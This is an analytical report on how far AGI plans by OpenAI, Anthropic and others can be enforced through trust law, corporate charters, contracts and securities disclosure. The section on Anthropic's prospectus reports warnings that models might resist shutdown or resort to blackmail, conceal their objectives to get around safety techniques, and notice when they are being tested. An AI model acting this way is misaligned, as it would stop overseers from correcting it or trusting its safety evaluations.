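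It was harder to decide whether a trust existed. A charitable trust requires a donor who intends to create it, identifiable property and a charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the money had come without conditions. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She would probably have blocked it if she had been sure that a trust existed. Fortune (2025) quotes her as saying that the balance would in that case "certainly tip toward plaintiffs".

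In January 2026 the judge sent Musk's case against OpenAI to trial, after reviewing private records that help show how someone might prove a stated intention false. In September 2017 Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman told him they supported that structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his personal files that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A B corp is a company with a certified social purpose, but here the term meant a for-profit.) Such plain evidence of a company's real intentions rarely turns up, and it did here only because the lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over its files.

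The same order also contains evidence that favours OpenAI. Musk had suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla so that Tesla could fund it. Altman sent Musk draft terms for a for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. At that stage of the case, the judge had to read the evidence in Musk's favour, so the order shows only that a jury could have believed him.

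By the time the trial opened on 27 April 2026, the fraud claims had gone. As Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, sets out, the verdict form covered three claims:

| Claim | Against | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's nonprofit | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | The same, plus OpenAI's for-profit corporation | August 2022 |
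| Aiding and abetting the breach | Microsoft | November 2021 |

Musk had sued in time only if the harm occurred after the cutoff dates that International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The judge thought the appeal would be hard to win, Fortune (2026) reports.

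No court has decided whether OpenAI's founding mission bound it to anything. The University of Western Australia commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce a nonprofit's duties. The time limit for suing is especially hard to meet with AGI plans, because they run for decades and companies revise them gradually. A donor who sues at the first small departure can show little harm, but one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. Musk had complained publicly as early as September 2020 that an exclusive licence for Microsoft seemed "like the opposite of open". Even if he had won, the ruling would have covered what OpenAI owed a donor as a nonprofit, not whether or how it should build AGI.

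### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public purpose in their charters. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named purpose, but doesn't specify how much weight each should get.

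When directors strike that balance, a court will treat them as having done their duty if they were informed, had no personal stake, and made a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Under the statute, the public purpose gives directors no duty to outsiders, so the people AGI is supposed to benefit can't sue over that purpose.

Only shareholders can sue over how the company balances profit against its mission, and only if they hold enough shares. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2 per cent of the stock. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, so that would be about $17 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft each hold far more, but hardly any employee or small investor could bring such a case. If the company lists on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough. Going public would therefore let many more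 people sue over whether OpenAI or Anthropic takes its purpose seriously, but investors are more likely to complain that the company sacrificed profit to its mission than the reverse.

If a suit succeeded, the court would usually order the company to stop or reconsider a decision. Directors are unlikely to owe damages, because under the statute failing to balance the required interests is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter says so. Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, and there is hardly any case law on such suits. Outside court, the main check is a report the company must give shareholders every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. The company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

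Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* quotes Anthropic's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." OpenAI's corporation has the same mission as its nonprofit, and neither company's clause includes a test of safety. Either company could probably give up on AGI without breaching its purpose, because OpenAI could try to ensure that somebody else's AGI was beneficial and Anthropic could maintain the AI it has. The clauses mostly permit directors to give up some profit for the company's purpose. If Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model because it seemed dangerous, the clause would help the board defend that decision to an angry shareholder.

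On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation seems to matter more for safety than Anthropic's status does, though Axios judged Anthropic's status "a bigger deal." On safety issues, OpenAI's directors must disregard profit, and two attorneys general can ask whether they did, while Anthropic's directors have to weigh humanity's benefit against profit. However, OpenAI still decides first what counts as a safety issue.

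Companies can also give up their benefit corporation status. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. In Delaware, a company can now usually remove its public purpose by a majority shareholder vote. OpenAI also needs its nonprofit's written approval and must give California advance notice.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Shareholders normally elect the directors who do the balancing, a separate problem that Anthropic has tried to solve. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing and exists to elect directors. The share of directors it elects grows as time passes and the company raises money, and the plan was for it to elect a majority within four years.

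The trust has used this power to choose Jay Kreps, a software executive, for the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. But this control is indirect. The trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and the directors they elect have the same duty as any others to balance profit and purpose. The trustees can replace a director who gets the balance wrong, but probably not in time to affect the decision they disliked.

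The trust's weak point is that a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees and the board can also agree on changes. Anthropic described the supermajority provision as a safeguard in case an untried structure went wrong, but it also means the trust is secure only while investors are too divided to use it. The trust's terms can be enforced by the company or by shareholders who have held a large stake for long enough. Because this is a private purpose trust and not a charitable one, it does not answer to an attorney general, and no public official has the role that Jennings has at OpenAI.

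### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI went further than either company's charter by making money depend on whether AGI existed. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm and received rights to commercialise its technology, but only for systems short of AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. After that decision, Microsoft would have kept its rights to the older models but had none to the AGI system. This served OpenAI's mission by preventing an investor from owning technology meant to benefit everyone. The test for AGI was the definition in OpenAI's Charter, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*.

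This put Microsoft at serious risk. It agreed to invest another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and OpenAI could cut it off by applying a definition that, as the first section showed, is open to much dispute. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Later reporting indicated that this test existed alongside the board's power to declare AGI and governed a separate set of rights.

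Accountants can check a profit figure more easily than "most economically valuable work", but profit doesn't measure what a system can do. A product could pass just by being popular, and a system that outperformed every scientist would fail if OpenAI gave it away. The phrase "capable of generating" also brings back some of the uncertainty, because a company that hasn't yet made $100 billion can only forecast that it will.

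The October 2025 restructuring added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies also reduced the contractual consequences of reaching AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, while its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel confirmed AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what standard of proof it would use.

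The companies announced on 27 April 2026, the day Musk's trial opened, that they had dropped the clause, so the panel never had to meet. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and it applies "regardless of how far the technology advances", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Someone familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to worry that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

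Over seven years, two companies with excellent lawyers and strong reasons to get the wording right tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and an expert panel, and ended up with calendar dates and a cap. This is good evidence that AGI is a bad trigger when a lot of money depends on it and one side gains by declaring it early. It is weaker evidence that no law could use the term. The immediate cause of the renegotiation, according to The Information, was OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon, and the clause was one of the things the companies traded. A legislature could also give a panel powers that a contract can't, such as demanding internal test results, but it would still have to tell the panel what to look for.

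The removal also made statements about AGI less informative to outsiders, because making them now carries less risk. Until April 2026, an official declaration of AGI would have started a process that could cause Microsoft large losses and lead to a dispute with OpenAI's largest shareholder. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, his statement had no effect under the agreement.

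For seven years, the clause was the closest thing to a binding rule on who could profit from AGI, but only the two companies could enforce it, and they could delete it without anyone else's approval.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter says the company is worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the Charter says, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but "a typical triggering condition might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years. People usually call this promise the assist clause.

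The clause is precise for a mission statement. It specifies a condition, a probability and what OpenAI would do, which would be a major sacrifice for the company. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in 2023, cited the clause and the cap on investors' returns as ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since removed the cap as part of its restructuring.

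The Charter doesn't say who judges whether each part of the condition is met, so in practice OpenAI decides. It would have to find that a rival shared its values and took safety seriously enough, then estimate the rival's chance of success, probably without seeing its unreleased models. The rival must also be ahead, so the condition would not apply if OpenAI thought that it was equally close to AGI, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic describes itself as a safety-focused company, and in October 2024 Amodei, its chief executive, forecast that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, within about two years. OpenAI could easily argue that this forecast did not meet the condition, because saying that AI "could" arrive by then does not mean that the chance is better than even.

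It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do. Assisting might mean handing over researchers and chips, or just sharing safety work. If two leading companies agreed that one would stop competing, they might also break competition law. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2021).

A rival could not sue for the help promised in OpenAI's Charter, because it has given OpenAI nothing in exchange and the Charter leaves the terms to a later agreement that either side could decline. The Charter also says that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Courts ordinarily enforce fiduciary duties, but humanity cannot bring a lawsuit to enforce this one.

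The two attorneys general could perhaps enforce the Charter's assist clause. Delaware's conditions require the new corporation to carry out its mission "using the principles" in the Charter, and the California Attorney General obtained an undertaking that it would publish the document. These terms give the clause a limited legal basis that it lacked before October 2025. OpenAI could publish the Charter without ever assisting anyone, and a change to the Charter is not among the events that require 21 days' notice. To show a breach of Delaware's condition, Attorney General Jennings would have to prove that a project met a test that OpenAI wrote loosely and applies itself.

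OpenAI may no longer stand by the promise. Altman's principles of April 2026 leave it out, and Euronews (2026) inferred from this that the company would no longer step aside. That may be a fair guess about OpenAI's attitude, but the new principles didn't repeal the Charter, and its full text, including the assist clause, was still on OpenAI's website in late June. If OpenAI has quietly dropped the clause, it has also broken Altman's more recent promise to be transparent about changes to its operating principles, and no outsider has a clear right to enforce that promise either.

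## What must a company with an AGI plan tell investors?

Investors have stronger rights than the rest of the public to hear about an AGI plan, and to sue if what they hear is false. A private company can sell shares to wealthy or professional investors without publishing anything, though it may not lie to them. When a company first offers shares to the public, US law requires it to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks in detail. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026.

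### What the law requires

Securities law is concerned with material facts, which the US Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) as those a reasonable investor is substantially likely to consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court said judges should weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its magnitude. An AGI plan is clearly material at a company that spends most of its money on it, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

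Under this test, human extinction oddly matters no more than an ordinary bankruptcy of the same probability, because an investor can't lose more than the whole investment. The blogger thezvi jokes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds will perform identically.

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, whether a company makes them in a filing, a blog post or a speech. It also prohibits half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a half-truth to a child who has eaten a whole cake telling his parents that he had dessert. Saying nothing is usually allowed. An investor who sues under the rule must prove that the speaker misled people knowingly or recklessly.

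Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter, but it covers only registration statements. If one contains a material falsehood or half-truth, or omits something that the SEC's rules require, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Usually they don't have to show that they read it. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence.

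The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies some protection for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans and objectives for future operations, such as "we intend to build AGI." Investors can't sue over such a statement if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautions about what could make it wrong. Even without the cautions, investors have to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. But the act excludes initial public offerings and companies that don't yet report to the SEC, so it doesn't protect Anthropic's prospectus or the plans OpenAI has announced while private.

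Courts give those statements some protection under an older doctrine. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by people who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The issuer said in the prospectus that it believed the casino would earn enough to repay the bonds, but it also explained in detail why the casino might not, and the court held that no reasonable investor could have been misled. General warnings don't give this protection, and neither do warnings that something "could" happen when it already has. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so, and in 2023 an appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning.

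Many statements about AGI are opinions that begin with "we believe". The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would expect to know. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer. Similarly, "We believe we will build AGI by 2028" could be misleading if nobody at the company had studied the question, or if its research leaders had concluded that the date was unrealistic. One researcher's doubts would probably not make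 the statement misleading.

The SEC also requires a list of risk factors, the material reasons the investment is speculative or risky. It discourages listing risks that would apply to any company, and it asks for a summary of at most two pages if the list is longer than 15 pages.

Suppose a chief executive says, "We expect to build AGI by 2028." The legal risk depends heavily on where the sentence appears:

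| Where it appears | What an investor must prove about the speaker's state of mind | Protection for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Keynote by a private company | Intent to mislead, or recklessness | The courts' doctrine on specific cautions |
| IPO prospectus | Nothing, unless the claim is that the speaker didn't believe the forecast | The courts' doctrine on specific cautions |
| Keynote by a listed company | Actual knowledge that the forecast was false | The 1995 act, if the cautions are adequate or the investor can't prove knowledge |

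An investor suing over a statement in a keynote must also connect it to a purchase or sale of securities, and usually has to show that people relied on it. The connection to a sale is easier to show for a statement in a prospectus, because a prospectus is written to sell shares.

Going public therefore makes an executive's later forecasts legally safer. At a keynote, the speaker only has to say that a forecast is forward-looking and that results may differ, and tell listeners where they can read about the risks. Amodei can now refer listeners to Anthropic's risk factors when he makes predictions.

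Public statements carry more legal risk just before an IPO, because a speech that promotes the company may count as an illegal offer of shares. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company went public, and Google added the text to its prospectus. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced in a few sentences that it had confidentially submitted a draft IPO filing, and it cited the SEC rule that allows such notices.

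### Anthropic's prospectus

The October version of Anthropic's prospectus ran to 335 pages, 93 of them risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the filing at nearly 440 pages. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) compare a September draft with the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI and so also has an AGI plan. The draft had about 80 pages of risks and 48 describing the business, while SpaceX used about 38 of 277 pages for risk factors when it went public in June. The gap is large, especially since SpaceX also faces the risks of a rocket business. But page counts are a poor measure of candour, because lawyers can fill pages with warnings that tell an investor very little.

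Anthropic told investors the same broad purpose that its charter states. In a letter at the front of its IPO filing, the founders wrote, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The company predicted that abundant AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had (KJZZ, *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records*, 2026). It also cited an estimate that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said the figure was probably too low. These are opinions, so an investor who sued over them would have to challenge the basis for them.

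thezvi finds a more concrete plan in the document. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The usual name for this process is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic listed it among the risks too. It warned that models could pass flaws on to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive faster than the company could evaluate and safeguard them.

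The best-known warning in Anthropic's prospectus is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company acknowledged that people inside it share this concern. It also said that models might resist shutdown or resort to something like blackmail to keep running.

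Other warnings concern Anthropic's ability to tell what is happening inside its own laboratory. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behaviour by these models, meaning behaviour their developers didn't intend, could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Nolan describes this as a risk that the company will lose visibility into its own operations. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". In the September draft, it had named the related problem that models may notice when someone is testing them.

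These warnings should interest regulators more than the warning about extinction. A safety test is only useful if the model behaves the same way outside it, and a developer told its future shareholders that it could not be sure its model would. Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Victims could then recover only what the company itself could pay.

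Anthropic also changed what it told investors while the offering was under way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself, calls for extra precautions when AI roughly doubles the rate of progress from a baseline, or when the company expects it to. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be nearing that threshold. By 10 November it was treating the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relies on Gizmodo. The change was a precaution based on where the technology seemed to be heading, and doesn't mean Claude can improve itself without people. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in one of the amended filings, Anthropic said it had not identified any current model as past the threshold.

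The timing fits the legal incentives. Courts judge a registration statement by whether it was true when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. If the company had decided that the threshold was met but left in a sentence saying it might be met soon, it would have risked a lawsuit like Facebook's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic also cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it warned about autonomous models. Mentioning any that involved its own models would protect it in the same way.

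### How much the warnings are worth

In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor. According to thezvi, the lawyers described it briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company played down the danger and tried to sound as normal as possible while claiming a great mission.

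The sentence about extinction in Anthropic's prospectus added little legal risk for the company and may well protect it. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, since such talk helped its brand, but that a prospectus is different because the company is liable for what it says there. This is partly right, because liability makes it dangerous to leave out a known risk. But investors don't sue a company for warning them about a disaster that never came, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

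Admissions about the past are better evidence, because a plaintiff could quote them, so a company has little reason to make them unless they are true. In an amended filing, for example, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always noticed promptly when its model development sped up, and that it might miss such a change again.

The September draft also gave no figure for safety spending, though it called the work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were uncertain. Wang and Soni point out that earlier that month Anthropic had reported using about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research on safety work in a sample week in July. That figure would be more useful than most of the risk factors to outsiders comparing what the company says about danger with what it does about it.

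Nearly all the warnings end with harm to Anthropic. If its models develop too quickly for its safety measures, the stated consequences include safety incidents, regulation and reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". If another company's AI causes a disaster, the stated danger is that the public and regulators will turn against the whole industry. The document lists people who don't want a data centre near their homes as a possible source of delay and expense. This is a sensible way to write for shareholders, and the law requires no more. Someone who owns no shares can learn a lot from the document, but not how likely Anthropic thinks its technology is to hurt them, or what the company would owe them if it did.

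### What the SEC approved, and what investors bought

The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November 2026, which allowed the company to complete the sale. SEC staff review a draft and can ask a company to explain, correct or support what it has written. They don't decide whether the business is a good idea, and it is a crime for a company to tell buyers that the SEC has approved its shares. The SEC could not have refused Anthropic's registration on the grounds that building very powerful AI is dangerous, as long as the company had disclosed the danger.

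Some American states used to go further than requiring disclosure. In 1980 Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's IPO because officials thought the price was too high for so risky a company. In 1996 Congress ended the states' power to block sales of shares listed on the main national exchanges. Even before then, the officials' mandate was to protect buyers from bad investments and didn't extend to harm from the product.

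Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on the day the registration took effect. Eight days earlier it had proposed a range of $70 to $78, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The underwriters exercised their full option to buy extra shares, and Anthropic (2026) announced at closing that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. Section 11 doesn't cover those shares because they were not registered.

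Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares one counts. Observer counted the shares outstanding after the sale and valued the company at about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share. The same count gives nearly $1.1 trillion at $83. The often-quoted figure of about $1.5 trillion presumably also includes shares that Anthropic has not yet issued, for example to employees and holders of its convertible notes.

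On either count, the warnings did not deter buyers. They may have lowered the price somewhat, but investors learned little new from them because Anthropic had talked about these dangers for years. Financial news seems to have mattered more. Some investors cut their valuation from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after Anthropic disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Investors also have no reason to pay less for the shares because of possible harm to other people, unless Anthropic would have to pay for it.

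Buyers also got little say over the plan. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A shareholder who reads the risk factors and wants the company to slow down can sell, or perhaps sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose, but can't outvote the founders. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He reasonably called this a governance issue "with potentially societal consequences", which disclosure to shareholders was never designed to handle.

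### False claims about AI

The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In its first such cases, in March 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to help choose investments, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim.

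In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for people to take orders, but human workers had to step in for the great majority of them. The commission imposed no fine, partly because Presto's finances were poor. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. According to prosecutors, he raised more than $42 million by saying the app completed purchases with AI, while contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere did the work by hand.

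All of these cases concerned what a product could do at the time. Investigators could check the claims by counting the orders a machine had handled or finding out whether the software existed. To bring a similar case over an AGI plan, they would need evidence of what the company intended. This is possible in principle, because the Supreme Court held in *The Wharf (Holdings) v. United International Holdings* (2001) that a company commits securities fraud if it sells an option to buy its shares while secretly intending never to honour it. The easiest case would be against a start-up that raised money to build AGI and then hired no researchers and bought no computing power. With a large developer, a claim about progress, such as "we are on track for AGI by 2028", would be easier to challenge than the plan itself, because internal test results might contradict it.

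### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI has also taken the first step towards selling shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, saying "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Mint, *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*). It had not decided on timing, and said a listing might be some way off because it wanted to do things that were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). KJZZ reports that by late October the listing was on hold and Altman had called going public that year "ill-advised" amid concern about AI safety.

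The public can't read a confidential draft registration statement, but OpenAI will have to publish its statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Until then, its plans for a personal AGI and an automated researcher remain in blog posts and interviews. An investor who felt misled by those would have to prove intent or recklessness.

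## Do companies do what they announced?

People can rarely prove in court what a company intended, so most have to treat an AGI plan as evidence of what the company will do. They can ask how much more likely the company is to build AGI, or to be careful about it, now that it has said it will.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it or by abandoning it later. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. For example, two friends arranging to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be. But a start-up looking for investors wants them to believe it is building AGI whether or not it is, so they learn much less from its announcement.

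A costly signal is better evidence. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. The price can be political, reputational or monetary. They describe four ways of sending one:

- A company ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models.
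- It sinks costs by paying at the outset, for example for a testing facility.
- It accepts instalment costs by agreeing to something it must keep paying for, such as continuing checks on how it uses its chips.
- It takes on reducible costs by paying up front for something that may repay the expense later, such as research into models that people can interpret.

A company that loses interest in AGI can still recover much of what it spent on a data centre by using it to run chatbots. A safety pledge is evidence of a company's intentions only to the extent that the company would suffer for breaking it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official might take a $10 billion purchase of chips as proof of a serious attempt at AGI, when the company mostly wanted them for advertising.

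The brief's example of restraint was Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company interested only in growth would have been reluctant to give up the chance to be first. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her about the comparison.

### A worked example

This table uses invented figures to show how differently a company's statements and its spending can affect a reasonable person's estimate of the chance that it will seriously attempt AGI.

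| Evidence | Multiplies the odds by | Odds, for to against | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The company announces an AGI plan | 2 | 2 to 9 | About 18% |
| It then commits very large sums to computing power | 20 | 40 to 9 | About 82% |

The multiplier of 2 means a serious company is twice as likely as an unserious one to make the announcement. The multiplier of 20 means that, among companies that have made it, a serious one is 20 times as likely as an unserious one to commit the money. If many companies would have bought the same chips for ordinary products, 20 is too high. Replacing it with 5 lowers the final probability to about 53 per cent.

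*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Some of that capacity will presumably serve Claude's existing customers, so not all of the amount is evidence of an attempt to build AGI. But a company whose only business is AI would be unlikely to sign such contracts unless it expected its models to become much more capable.

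How much an announcement should change someone's estimate also depends on where that estimate started. If someone already thought it 95 per cent likely that OpenAI was seriously trying to build AGI, doubling the odds would raise their estimate to only 97 per cent. An announcement is therefore most informative when it comes from a company nobody had thought of as an AGI developer.

A company's spending on chips doesn't help predict whether it will be careful, because a careless company would buy them too. Nearly every large developer promises to take safety seriously. If careful and careless companies are equally likely to make that promise, it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how careful a company will be.

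### Goals for what the technology will do

In October 2025 Altman set a goal for OpenAI to have an automated AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

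OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and the company found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. It used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain results. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

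OpenAI set this goal, defined it and judged for itself whether it had met it. An outside examiner might have been stricter, but the company published the figures a sceptic would want, and the change in how its researchers work seems real. This is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI tries to do what it announces about automating research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had mixed feelings about how fast this was happening. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published an essay at the same time, calling for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

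Meta has kept to the first half of its January 2024 plan, which was to build general intelligence and open-source it. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's capital spending, much of it on data centres and servers, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. David Thiel, who had dismissed the plan as vaporous, underestimated how much Meta would spend on it.

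Meta's promise of openness has lasted less well. Zuckerberg was qualifying it by July 2025. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model, without publishing its weights, the learned numbers that anyone else would need to run it. Meta did publish the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, that August, so it has retreated from full openness without giving up open models. It originally promised to open-source general intelligence "responsibly", a word that lets it claim to have kept the promise whatever it withholds.

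The dates executives give are the least reliable part of these plans. In 2020 Elon Musk told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In April 2024 he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. Both periods ended without such a system, and in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year and no later than 2027. But his missed dates didn't mean he wasn't serious. In 2024 his company xAI put together a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips in about four months.

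All of these companies could afford to keep trying, so judging AGI plans only by them makes the plans look more reliable than they are. Adept, a start-up founded in 2022 to build what it called useful general intelligence, gave up its original plan. In June 2024 it said that continuing would have meant devoting too much attention to raising money, and its chief executive and several co-founders left for Amazon.

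### Two safety promises

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to research on superalignment, meaning ways to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

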